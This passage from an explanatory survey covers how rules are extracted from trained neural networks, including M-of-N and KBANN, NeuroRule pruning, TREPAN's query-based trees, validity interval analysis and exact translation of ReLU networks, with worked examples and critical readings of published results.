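6. **Simplify.** Two heavy inputs are enough and one is not, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

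Few real units allow such a clean removal in step 3. The program therefore also runs through the training examples, sets the contribution of one group at a time to zero, and removes any group that no example needs. This shortens the rules, but a removed group could still matter for an input unlike the training examples.

Simplification can also produce several rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit that is on when

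5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

This is equivalent to three rules: two of the first group; one of the first group and two of the second; or all of the second group. Without M-of-N conditions, the same unit would need 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. If simplification would replace one rule with more than five, the program keeps the weights.

The algorithm avoids the exponential search because it handles groups of links rather than individual links. Towell and Shavlik estimate that its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit.

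### Putting rules in before taking them out

The M-of-N algorithm is the last stage of a cycle that starts with rules written by people. In the first stage, a program called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network) translates these rules into a network. Each condition and each conclusion gets its own unit, and heavily weighted links connect each rule's conditions to its conclusion. If two rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN adds a unit for each rule. It also adds links with low weights, so that training can add conditions missing from the rules. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

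Ordinary training on examples then adjusts the weights and biases, which can refine a rule. For example, if the "all three" version of the majority network is too strict for the training examples, training might raise its bias from −10 to −6. The M-of-N algorithm would then extract "at least 2 of 3".

The original rules also provide names for the units. A unit that initially represented the conclusion "minus-35 region present" keeps this label in the extracted rules. This assumes that training has not changed what the unit responds to.

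### The molecular-biology experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested the cycle on two problems for which examples and approximate rules existed. In each, the network had to classify short sequences of DNA, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, G, T and C.

The first problem was to recognise promoters, the sites where an enzyme binds to DNA to start expressing a gene. The data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. Fourteen rules from the biological literature described two binding regions, called minus-35 and minus-10, and the shape of the DNA around them. The rules were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters.

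The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. Each example was a sequence of 60 nucleotides with one of two kinds of boundary, or neither, at its centre. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples and 21 rules based on textbooks.

They compared the M-of-N rules with the trained networks, with SUBSET and with three methods that do not use a network:

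- EITHER, which edits the initial rules directly until they fit the training examples;
- C4.5, a widely used program that learns decision trees from examples alone and converts them into rules;
- LINUS, used here as a version of C4.5 that can also test whether the conclusions of the initial rules hold.

They repeated tenfold cross-validation ten times, each time dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. The figures for EITHER came from an earlier thesis and covered only promoters, because EITHER could not handle the negations in the splice-junction rules.

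On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method and did not differ significantly from the networks. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, the networks, C4.5 and LINUS did not differ significantly, while SUBSET did much worse. The evidence for an advantage over methods without a network therefore comes from one problem with 106 examples.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
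|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the initial rules | 50% | 61% |
| Fidelity of the M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of the SUBSET rules | 87% | 86% |
| Fidelity of the M-of-N rules where the network was wrong | 10% | 31% |
| Number of SUBSET rules | 322 | 364 |

The fidelity figures are for the training examples, so they do not show how closely the rules follow the network on new sequences. The row for the network's errors matters most to someone checking the network. On promoters, the rules reproduced only one in ten of its mistakes. That figure probably rests on few cases, since the networks had trained on these examples, but it suggests that a reviewer reading the rules would have missed most of the errors.

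Towell and Shavlik attribute the difference to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. Removing weak links removes some of these features too. In earlier tests the promoter rules had been more accurate than the networks, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers changed the training to reduce overfitting. Their explanation is plausible, and it means that removing weak links can make the rules better predictors but less faithful descriptions of the network.

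The M-of-N rule sets were far smaller than those from SUBSET. From a promoter network with about 3,000 links, the algorithm extracted nine rules, five fewer than the researchers had started with. But the count treats a rule with weights as a single rule. One of the nine states that the minus-10 region is present if

3.0 × (matches among four nucleotides) + 1.8 × (matches among two others) > 10

A reader has to work out that this means either all four of the first group, or three of the first and at least one of the second. Towell and Shavlik themselves call the rules "somewhat murky", though much clearer than the network.

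The extracted rules allow partial matches where the initial rules required every nucleotide to match, and they omit the initial rules about the shape of the DNA. EITHER also dropped these rules, so the M-of-N algorithm is less likely to be the cause, but a biologist would have to judge whether the omission makes sense.

DNA may be an unusually favourable subject. A promoter can work if enough of several possible bonds form, which is close to an M-of-N condition. Towell and Shavlik concede that such problems may be ideal for their method. They also note that both sets of initial rules were too specific, a situation in which KBANN does slightly better.

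To control how wrong the initial rules were, they used the MONK's problems, two artificial tasks with 432 examples and known correct rules. They deliberately damaged the rules, trained a network starting from the damaged version, and measured how many examples it took to recover the right answers. In all but one of the cases they plotted, the M-of-N rules needed less training data than the network itself to classify every example correctly.

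On the second task, in which exactly two of six conditions must hold, the cycle could do worse with a bad set of initial rules than an ordinary network with none. Networks that started from 7 of the 15 damaged versions of the task's rules could not learn even the training examples, while an ordinary network with random initial weights learned the task reliably from 47% of the examples.

### Pruning the network and grouping its activations

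Another family of methods needs no initial rules. It simplifies the network until there are few enough links and activation values to list. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. Train the network with a penalty on its weights, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero.
2. Remove links with small weights, retrain, and repeat for as long as accuracy stays above a chosen level, in their experiments 90%.
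3. For each hidden unit, group similar activations and replace each activation with the average of its group. If accuracy falls too far, use narrower groups.
4. List every combination of grouped values, calculate the network's output for each, and write rules from the hidden units to the output.
5. Write rules that state which inputs produce each grouped value.
6. Substitute the rules from step 5 into those from step 4, so that the hidden units disappear.

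They call steps 3 to 6 the RX algorithm. In their main example, the network had to assign invented people to group A or group B. The correct answer depended only on age and salary. People under 40, for instance, belonged to group A if they earned between 50,000 and 100,000. The records also contained seven other attributes, such as the make of the person's car. The researchers also altered the training data slightly.

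Pruning reduced the network from a reported 386 links to 17, with seven inputs and three hidden units. Grouping the hidden units' values left three, two and three values respectively, giving 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations to examine. One rule produced by substitution required a person to be both under 40 and over 60, so the researchers discarded it. The remaining four rules for group A matched the formula used to generate the data. C4.5 produced eight rules for group A, including one that used the value of the person's house, which was irrelevant.

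The comparison favoured the network in one respect, because the researchers had divided salaries into steps of 25,000 and ages into steps of ten years before training, and every limit in the true formula falls on a boundary between steps. C4.5 had to find the limits itself and produced figures such as 98,469. On test data for the eight formulas that Lu and colleagues report, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 for three, equally accurate for one and less accurate for four.

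Grouping can change the answer in borderline cases, as the outputs that Lu and colleagues list for the 18 combinations make it possible to calculate. With the first two hidden units at −1 and 0, the output for group A is 0.93 if the third unit is at 0.24, and 0.11 if it is at 1. Now suppose that a person's data put the third unit at 0.64:

- Before grouping, the sum entering the output unit lies on a straight line between 2.59 (which gives 0.93) and −2.09 (which gives 0.11). At 0.64 it is about 0.13, so the output is 0.53 and the answer is group A.
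- After grouping, 0.64 becomes 1, because 1 is closer than 0.24. The output is 0.11 and the answer is group B.

The accuracy check in step 3 may not catch this. A few changed answers among 1,000 training cases hardly affect accuracy, and they raise it if the network was wrong about those cases.

How often this happens depends on how many activations lie between the groups. Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010) used almost the same grouping procedure on breast cancer data in *Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*. Their smallest pruned network had one hidden unit, and its grouped activation value was 0.987 for 238 of the 350 training cases, −0.986 for 106 and 0.004 for only 6. With so few activations near the middle, grouping probably changed very little.

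Later variants changed individual steps. FERNN avoids the repeated retraining. It keeps the hidden units whose activations are most informative about the correct class, divides each unit's activation range into two intervals, and treats only the inputs with large weights as relevant. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) describes a method for hidden units that still have too many inputs after pruning. For each such unit, the method trains a small new network to predict the unit's grouped value, prunes that network and extracts rules from it, repeating the process if necessary.

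NeuroRule requires binary inputs, so it has to divide quantities such as age into ranges beforehand. Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear* removes this restriction by using oblique rules. On data from 297 heart patients, they pruned a network to two hidden units and ten links. The resulting rules were as accurate as the pruned network, at 86% on the training data and 80% on the test data.

For women with certain other characteristics, one of these rules predicts no heart disease if

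C₄ + 21.87 · C₁₀ ≤ 90.07

where C₄ and C₁₀ are two of the continuous measurements. The rule looks informative, but in these data C₄ is never below 94 and C₁₀ is never negative. No patient can meet the condition, so the network predicts heart disease for every woman in this group. The rule is true of the network and short, yet a reader who does not know the range of C₄ would misunderstand what the network does.

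### Limits of the weight-based methods

Most of these methods work only on specially prepared networks. Towell and Shavlik state that networks with random initial weights violate the assumptions of their M-of-N algorithm. Blassig's method, as summarised by Setiono and Liu, restricts every weight to −6, 0 or 6 and every bias to −3 or 3. NeuroRule can start from ordinary random weights, but its rules describe the pruned network, which Lu and colleagues say is less accurate than the one they first trained. If a hospital already uses a network, rules from a pruned and retrained copy are at best indirect evidence about the original.

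For the rules to be readable, the hidden units also need a meaning. Towell and Shavlik found that the units in their networks usually kept their initial meaning, but they warn that it can shift greatly when the initial rules lack a concept the task requires. Training then changes an existing unit to represent the missing concept, which makes the unit's old label misleading. NeuroRule needs no labels because it eliminates the hidden units by substitution. This multiplies the number of rules, since each output rule must be combined with the rules for every hidden unit it mentions, which is manageable with 17 links but not with thousands.

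Small errors can add up from one layer to the next, even when the rule for each unit is correct. For example, a network might have three hidden units, each a copy of the majority network with its own three inputs, and an output unit with weights of 4 and a bias of −11. If exactly two inputs of each copy are on, each hidden unit has an activation of 0.88. The rules round this to 1, which makes the output unit's sum 12 − 11 = 1 and the answer "yes". The network's actual sum is 3 · 4 · 0.88 − 11, or about −0.4, so its answer is "no".

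A steeper sigmoid pushes activations closer to 0 or 1, which reduces the error from rounding them. Towell and Shavlik multiply the sigmoid's argument by at least 5 when they retrain the biases, and Iqbal recommends training the network from the start with a factor above 100. Both remedies change the network so that the rules fit it better. Each additional hidden layer adds another rounding step, which makes layer-by-layer extraction from deep networks harder.

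The main experiments with these methods are about thirty years old, as are the decision-tree programs they compete against. Kamruzzaman and Islam were still building on NeuroRule's plan in 2010. The count of published methods by El Mekkaoui and colleagues doesn't show which ones people still use.

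## Learning rules by querying the network

Pedagogical methods submit chosen inputs, called queries, to the network and fit a rule set to its outputs. This avoids the special training and rounding errors of weight-based methods. Because the rules should match the network even where it is wrong, these methods also replace the correct outputs in the training data with the network's outputs. Queries take little computation, so the main difficulty is deciding which inputs to submit.

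### Widening a range around one example

One approach starts from a single example and generalises it. Saito and Nakano trained a medical network on 300 patients, and it diagnosed almost as well as a symbolic expert system. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, says they found rules by generalising training examples step by step and testing each generalisation against the network. For a continuous input, this means widening a range around the example's value until the network's answer changes.

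With inputs between 0 and 1, the majority network outputs "yes" for the example (0.9, 0.9, 0.3). Lowering x₁ alone changes the output at x₁ = 0.3, where the three inputs add up to 1.5. The same is true of x₂, while changing x₃ alone never changes the output. Combining these three ranges gives the rule "if x₁ > 0.3 and x₂ > 0.3, then y > 0.5", which is false for (0.4, 0.4, 0).

The method therefore has to widen the ranges together. Once x₃ can be as low as 0 and x₂ is at least 0.9, x₁ can fall only to 0.6. The resulting rule, "if x₁ > 0.6 and x₂ ≥ 0.9, then y > 0.5", is correct, but widening x₂ first would have given a different rule. The rule is easy to check here because raising an input never lowers the output, so only the lowest values in the ranges need testing. In a network with hidden layers, y can fall to 0.5 or below anywhere inside the ranges, and a few queries may miss it.

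Craven describes a two-query test for rules with yes/no conditions. The first query turns on the inputs that the rule requires to be on and turns all the others off. The second also turns on the inputs that the rule requires to be off. The rule passes if the answer is "yes" to the first query and "no" to the second. This test can accept a false rule. Suppose the majority network has two more inputs, x₄ and x₅, each with a weight of −4. The rule "if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 0, then y > 0.5" passes, because the sum is 2 in the first query and −2 in the second. But the rule is false because it doesn't mention x₅, which can also turn the output off.

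Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, groups Saito and Nakano's method with the weight-based searches, and it does share their problem of scale. With 20 yes/no inputs there are 3²⁰ possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion, because a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. Limiting each rule to at most four inputs reduces this to 87,441. Saito and Nakano also skipped combinations that never occurred in the training data.

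Craven points out another difficulty with generalising from examples. As the rules accumulate, it becomes harder to find inputs that none of them covers. A decision tree avoids this because every input ends up at one of its leaves.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, the best-known method that learns a tree from queries, can use the network to label more inputs wherever it runs short of examples. An ordinary tree learner such as C4.5 cannot do this, so it has fewer examples to work with after every split. Dancey gives an example from one of the MONK's problems, in which a robot belongs to a class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. C4.5 had 124 training examples and correctly split on jacket colour first. That left 95 examples spread over three branches, and C4.5 then split on irrelevant features, such as whether the robot wore a tie. The tree classified 76% of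 the 432 possible robots correctly, while a network trained on the same examples classified all of them correctly.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Label the training examples with the network's answers, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf with the highest priority score.
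3. If too few training examples reach this leaf, generate more inputs that would reach it and ask the network to label them.
4. Find the best test for separating the inputs with different answers, and replace the leaf with this test and two new leaves.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

**The priority score.** For a leaf n, the score is

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. A leaf with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. A leaf with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. The score is the share of all inputs that the tree currently gets wrong at that leaf, and therefore the most that further splitting there could add to the tree's fidelity. Growing the tree in this order, called best-first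 growth, means that a user who stops early still gets the splits that looked most valuable.

Each example that TREPAN generates to query the network must satisfy the tests on the path to its leaf. TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. For yes/no features, it uses the observed frequencies. For continuous features, it places a small bell curve on each observed value and adds the curves up.

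An M-of-N test complicates this because there are several ways to pass it. TREPAN selects conditions at random, favouring the more probable ones, until enough of them hold, and then draws the remaining values freely. This doesn't quite reproduce the right proportions. Suppose a leaf receives the examples with at least two of the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ on, and each input is on half the time. A quarter of the examples at this leaf should be (1, 1, 1), but the procedure generates that example half the time. TREPAN also never uses the same input in two M-of-N tests on one path, since finding values that satisfy both could take a very long time.

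**Splits.** To find an M-of-N test, TREPAN first picks the best test with one condition. It then tries adding a condition, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, and continues as long as the split improves. In Craven's later version, the measure of improvement is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer. If a share p of the inputs gets the answer "yes", the uncertainty is

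H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 when the answers are evenly divided and 0 when they are all the same. The gain is the uncertainty before the split minus the average uncertainty of the two sides after it, with each side weighted by its number of inputs.

**Stopping rules.** A leaf becomes final when it almost certainly contains inputs with only one answer. If every input seen there has the same answer, Craven's formula for the number of inputs needed is

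z²(1 − ε)/ε

where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on the required confidence. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and the leaf needs 52 inputs. Such a leaf can still contain exceptions, so its rule has no guarantee of matching the network everywhere. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size limit set by the user. The later version can save some examples to choose the most faithful of the trees grown along the way, and it merges neighbouring leaves that give the same answer.

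### TREPAN on the majority network

Suppose all eight combinations of inputs to the majority network are equally common. If each test uses a single input, the tree first splits on x₁. It outputs "yes" if x₁ is on and "no" if it is off, which is wrong for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Each leaf has a reach of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.75, so each scores 0.125.

The tree next tests x₂ where x₁ = 1. The leaf for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 is correct, but the leaf for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 still covers one "yes" and one "no". The fidelity of the whole tree remains 75%, because the leaf's score of 0.125 was only an upper limit on the improvement from splitting it. Separating the "yes" from the "no" requires a test of x₃. The branch where x₁ = 0 also needs tests of x₂ and x₃, so the complete tree has five tests and six leaves.

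An M-of-N test needs far less. The search proceeds like this:

| Test | Information gain |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 0.19 |
| At least 1 of {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1} | 0.31 |
| At least 2 of {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1} | 0.31 |
| At least 2 of {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1} | 1.00 |

Each of the two-condition tests is one step from the last test. The finished tree has one test and two leaves, and matches the network completely.

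### The original experiments

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting Congress members' parties from their votes. The promoter data set was larger and more complex than the 106 sequences described earlier. Each tree could have at most 15 tests, and TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each one. They compared TREPAN with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a similar program that uses M-of-N tests. All percentages are for test examples the programs had not seen.

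| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 303 | 468 | 20,000 | 435 |
| Inputs | 13 | 57 | 64 | 15 |
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
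| Tests per tree, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests per tree, ID2-of-3 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| Tests per tree, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions per tree, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those from the other two programs on every problem, and the differences were statistically significant except on promoters. They also had fewer tests, although an M-of-N test takes longer to read. They had about as many conditions as C4.5's trees for heart disease and voting, twice as many for promoters, and far fewer for protein coding.

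The fidelity figures are harder to judge. On promoters, TREPAN's tree and the network differ in accuracy by only three percentage points, but they give different answers for one sequence in seven. Craven and Shavlik also don't report how often C4.5's trees agree with the networks, which would show how much the queries contribute. For heart disease, the accuracy figures put a limit on that agreement. C4.5's accuracy is 13.5 points below the network's, so the two must disagree on at least 13.5% of patients, and C4.5's fidelity can't exceed 86.5%. On the other three problems, the accuracy figures don't rule out that C4.5's trees matched the networks as well as TREPAN's did.

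Craven's thesis extends the tests to six problems, with at least 10,000 inputs per split and up to 31 tests per tree. Fidelity ranged from 89% to 97%. In one case the trees were extracted from an ensemble of 20 networks whose outputs were combined. TREPAN's trees were significantly more accurate than those of both competitors on three problems, but an improved ID2-of-3 did significantly better than TREPAN on predicting stress in English words. The extracted trees were not always easy to read. For promoters, they averaged 105.5 conditions, compared with only 7 for C4.5's. Craven chose problems on which networks predict better than ordinary trees. Extraction is most useful on such problems, but the results don't show how TREPAN compares on others.

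### C4.5Rule-PANE and REFNE

Two later methods generate all their artificial inputs at the start instead of leaf by leaf. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) describes both and compares them with TREPAN and two other methods. C4.5Rule-PANE creates inputs by drawing each feature's value at random from its range, then uses the network to label both these inputs and the training examples. It then runs C4.5's rule learner on the combined data.

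REFNE, which Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003) developed for ensembles, generates inputs in the same way but has its own rule learner. The learner first divides continuous inputs into ranges. It then looks for a single value, such as x₁ = 1, for which the ensemble gives all the inputs the same answer. If it finds none, it tries pairs of values and then triples, but no more than three because its developers considered longer rules unintelligible. A rule must also reach a fidelity threshold set by the user.

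Across the majority network's eight possible inputs, six pairs of values each determine the output, and no single value does. REFNE therefore finds the same six rules as the weight-based search, without using the weights.

### When the queries are unrealistic

Drawing each input separately ignores any relationship between the inputs. Suppose that the majority network helps to diagnose an infection, with these inputs:

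- x₁ = 1 if the patient's temperature is above 38 °C;
- x₂ = 1 if the patient's temperature is above 100.4 °F;
- x₃ = 1 if the patient has a rash.

The two temperatures are the same, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Suppose half of all patients have a fever, and half have a rash, whether or not they have a fever. Among real patients, the two temperature inputs always outweigh the rash, so the network outputs "yes" exactly when the patient has a fever.

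If a method draws the three inputs independently, half of its queries describe patients who have a fever in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, or the reverse. For these impossible patients, the rash decides the answer. The table compares three rule sets:

| Rule set | Fidelity on independent queries | Fidelity on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if x₁ = 1, otherwise "no" | 75% | 100% |
| "Yes" if x₃ = 1, otherwise "no" | 75% | 50% |
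| "Yes" if at least 2 of 3 inputs are on, otherwise "no" | 100% | 100% |

The fever rule and the rash rule look equally good on the independent queries, although the rash rule is no better than a coin toss for real patients. The third rule set is faithful in both columns, but a doctor would conclude from it that a rash can make up for a missing sign, which never happens with a real patient. REFNE would find two short rules in the real data, one for x₁ = 1 and one for x₁ = 0. After adding the artificial patients, it would need all six longer rules.

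TREPAN is less exposed to this problem than the example suggests, because it combines the queries with real training examples. But the real examples can be a small minority. In the heart-disease experiments, about 270 patients were available for training each time, so roughly three quarters of the 1,000 inputs at the first split were artificial. With 10,000 inputs, about 97% are artificial. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples, so their figures don't have the problem shown in the middle column of the table.

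Drawing values evenly from the whole range, as C4.5Rule-PANE and REFNE do, adds another distortion. If incomes in a dataset run from 0 to 10 million, about half of the artificial people earn more than 5 million. Drawing values according to their observed frequencies avoids this, but it doesn't prevent impossible combinations. Dancey recommends modelling the data to avoid wasting queries on houses with one bedroom and five bathrooms, but drawing the two numbers separately will still produce such houses if the data contain some with one bedroom and others with five bathrooms.

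Unusual queries can be useful. If x₁ and x₂ came from two thermometers, one could fail, and the hospital would want to know that the rash then decides the diagnosis. Craven also considers it reasonable to sample inputs evenly for someone who wants a description that is equally faithful everywhere. He chose realistic inputs for TREPAN because a small tree often cannot match the network everywhere, and should then match it where cases occur.

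### More realistic queries and what they cost

TREPAN reduces the problem by re-estimating the distributions further down the tree, using only the training examples that reach a given node. After a split on x₁, every real patient on the "fever" side has x₂ = 1, so new queries there have x₂ = 1 too. This doesn't help with the first split, and it wouldn't help after a split on x₃, because x₁ and x₂ would still vary independently in the queries on both sides.

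The drawback is that each estimate is based on fewer examples. TREPAN therefore uses the new distributions only if their difference from those higher in the tree is statistically significant. ExTree, Dancey's variant with ordinary single-input tests, re-estimates the distributions at every node.

Another option is to use real inputs for which nobody knows the correct answer. Craven mentions recorded sensor readings from a robot and DNA sequences that biologists have not yet characterised. The network labels these inputs, and none of them are impossible cases. But only a few reach the deeper parts of the tree. Collecting 1,000 inputs for a leaf that receives 1% of cases requires about 100,000 in total. A good simulation of the problem, where one exists, can provide as many as needed.

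More recent methods model the inputs jointly. Vilone and Longo describe Model Extraction, which fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the data and trains a decision tree on inputs drawn from that mixture. In the infection example, one part of the mixture could represent patients with a fever and another those without, so x₁ and x₂ would nearly always agree. A joint model has more to estimate than separate distributions, so it needs more data. Bell curves also extend beyond the observed values, so some impossible cases can remain near the edges. Vilone and Longo also describe Mimic Rule Explanation, which stays closer to real data. It selects representative examples and widens a region around each until the network's answer changes, much as in the first example of this section. Its queries can still become unrealistic as the region grows.

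The simplest precaution is to measure fidelity on real examples that were not used in the extraction. This exposes the rash rule but not the misleading 2-of-3 rule, which matches the network on every real patient. Removing one of two strongly correlated inputs before training prevents the problem, but it changes the network and doesn't help with one already in use. Vilone and Longo removed such inputs from all 15 of their datasets to make training more reliable, so their comparison is little guide to how well the five methods work with strongly correlated inputs.

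## Exact rules and the cost of checking them

A rule can match the network on every tested input and still be false. For the majority network, with inputs between 0 and 1, the rule "if x₁ ≥ 0.7 and x₂ ≥ 0.7, then y > 0.5" fails at (0.7, 0.7, 0), where the weighted sum plus the bias is −0.4. But counterexamples make up only 1/540 of the region the rule covers, so a test on 100 random inputs from that region would find none 83% of the time, and a test on 1,000 would find none 16% of the time.

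Testing is proof only when it covers every possible input. That is easy for the majority network, whose three binary inputs have eight combinations, but 30 binary inputs have more than a billion. Continuous inputs have infinitely many, so a proof has to cover a whole range of values at once.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, describes a method that proves a rule by assuming that a counterexample exists and looking for a contradiction. It works as follows:

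1. **Assign intervals.** Each unit gets an interval in which its activation must lie. The rule's condition sets the intervals of the inputs it mentions, and every other unit starts with the full range from 0 to 1.
2. **Negate the conclusion.** To prove "y > 0.5", the program gives the output the interval from 0 to 0.5.
3. **Undo the sigmoid.** The program converts the interval of each hidden and output unit into limits on its weighted sum. Between one layer and the next, all the constraints are now linear.
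4. **Go forwards.** For each unit in the later layer, the program finds the lowest and highest sums that the constraints allow, and narrows the unit's interval to match.
5. **Go backwards.** It does the same for the activations in the earlier layer.
6. **Repeat** for all layers. If the constraints contradict each other, there is no counterexample and the rule is true. If the intervals stop shrinking first, the rule remains undecided.

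Steps 4 and 5 use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

The rule "if x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≥ 0.8, then y > 0.5" takes one forward step. The program sets x₁ and x₂ to [0.8, 1], x₃ to [0, 1] and y to [0, 0.5]. An output of at most 0.5 requires a sum of at most 0. But the lowest sum that the inputs allow is

4 · 0.8 + 4 · 0.8 + 4 · 0 − 6 = 0.4

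This is a contradiction, so the rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs in its range.

For the false rule with limits of 0.7, the lowest sum is −0.4, so there is no contradiction, but the backward step still narrows the search for a counterexample. A sum of at most 0 means that the three inputs add up to at most 1.5, so x₁ and x₂ can be at most 0.8 and x₃ at most 0.1. Any counterexample must lie in this small region, and (0.7, 0.7, 0) is one.

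The method can also fail to prove a true rule. Thrun attributes this to analysing each layer of weights separately, which makes the intervals too cautious. The following network, with inputs between 0 and 1, shows how it happens:

h₁ = σ(4x₁ − 2), h₂ = σ(2 − 4x₁)

h₃ = σ(4x₂ − 2), h₄ = σ(2 − 4x₂)

y = σ(4h₁ + 4h₂ + 4h₃ + 4h₄ − 7)

The hidden units h₁ and h₂ always add up to 1, as do h₃ and h₄. The output is therefore always σ(1), or 0.73, and the rule "y > 0.5 for every input" is true. The intervals, however, only limit each hidden unit to between 0.12 and 0.88. They don't rule out all four being 0.12 at once, which would make the output almost 0. No interval shrinks, and the analysis ends without an answer.

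Splitting the problem helps. If the program divides the range of each input into eight equal parts, a single forward step proves the rule in each of the 64 resulting boxes. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and ten inputs divided the same way would give more than a billion.

Thrun also finds rules by widening ranges around one example, much as Saito and Nakano did, but keeps each wider rule only if the analysis proves it. Candidate rules can also come from other sources, such as a decision tree trained on the same data.

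Thrun tested this on a network that predicts where the tip of a robot arm will be from the angles of its five joints. Some joint positions would drive the arm into the table it stands on, and the rules had to separate these from the safe ones. One rule classifies a position as safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5° and the third at no more than 27.3°. The rule began with ten limits, two per joint, and the analysis proved that eight were unnecessary. It covers 17.1% of all joint positions.

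On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of joint positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The article also gives 11 as the number of rules needed to cover half, which doesn't fit these figures. The remaining positions lie near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe, which no finite number of box-shaped rules can cover completely. The proofs also apply only to the network, so if the network predicts the tip's position wrongly, the arm can still hit the table under a rule proved "safe".

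### Translating a ReLU network exactly

Many newer networks use a different function in their hidden layers, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" when it isn't. The network's activation pattern is the list of hidden units that are on. Within one pattern, each unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged, and the others output zero. The network's output is then a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so the network is linear within that pattern.

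A ReLU version of the majority network needs two hidden units. With s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, it computes

y = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2)

| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output y | Answer at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | s ≤ 1 | 0 | no |
| on | off | 1 < s ≤ 2 | s − 1 | yes if s > 1.5 |
| on | on | s > 2 | 1 | yes |
| off | on | never | | |

The table is already an exact rule set. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) produce such a rule set as a decision tree in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*. Each test in the tree checks whether one hidden unit is on, and the tests proceed layer by layer. Each path from the first test to a leaf corresponds to one activation pattern, and the leaf contains the linear formula for the output. Their program then removes paths whose conditions contradict each other, such as the path for the last row of the table.

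The difficulty is the number of paths. Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of possible patterns, so 30 units allow 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Usually only some of them occur. Suppose the 30 units form a single hidden layer and the network has three inputs. Each unit then switches on at a plane in three-dimensional space, and 30 planes divide that space into at most 4,526 regions. Even a few thousand oblique rules are more than anyone would read, and with 30 inputs all 1.07 billion patterns are possible.

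### NN2Rules

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) writes the conditions in terms of the original inputs, which makes each rule easier to read. Every input must be a category with a fixed list of values, such as a colour, so users first have to divide numbers such as ages into ranges, as with NeuroRule. The network must give a yes/no answer. Its hidden units can be ReLU or sigmoid, but the method approximates a sigmoid unit as on or off, so the translation is exact only for ReLU networks.

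Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. The colour is red or yellow, and the size is small, medium or big. After simplification, the two hidden units are

n₁ = ReLU(3r + g − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(r + g − 1)

where r is 1 for a red tomato and g is 1 for a medium or big one. The answer is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is greater than 1. For a red tomato that isn't small, both units equal 1 and the total is 2. For every other tomato both are 0. The network's rule is therefore that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big.

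For larger networks, the program works forwards through the layers. It finds the combinations of input values that switch each unit on or off, and lists the unit's linear formula for each combination. It then merges these lists to get the formulas for the next layer. For a ReLU network, the full rule set has a fidelity of 100% by construction.

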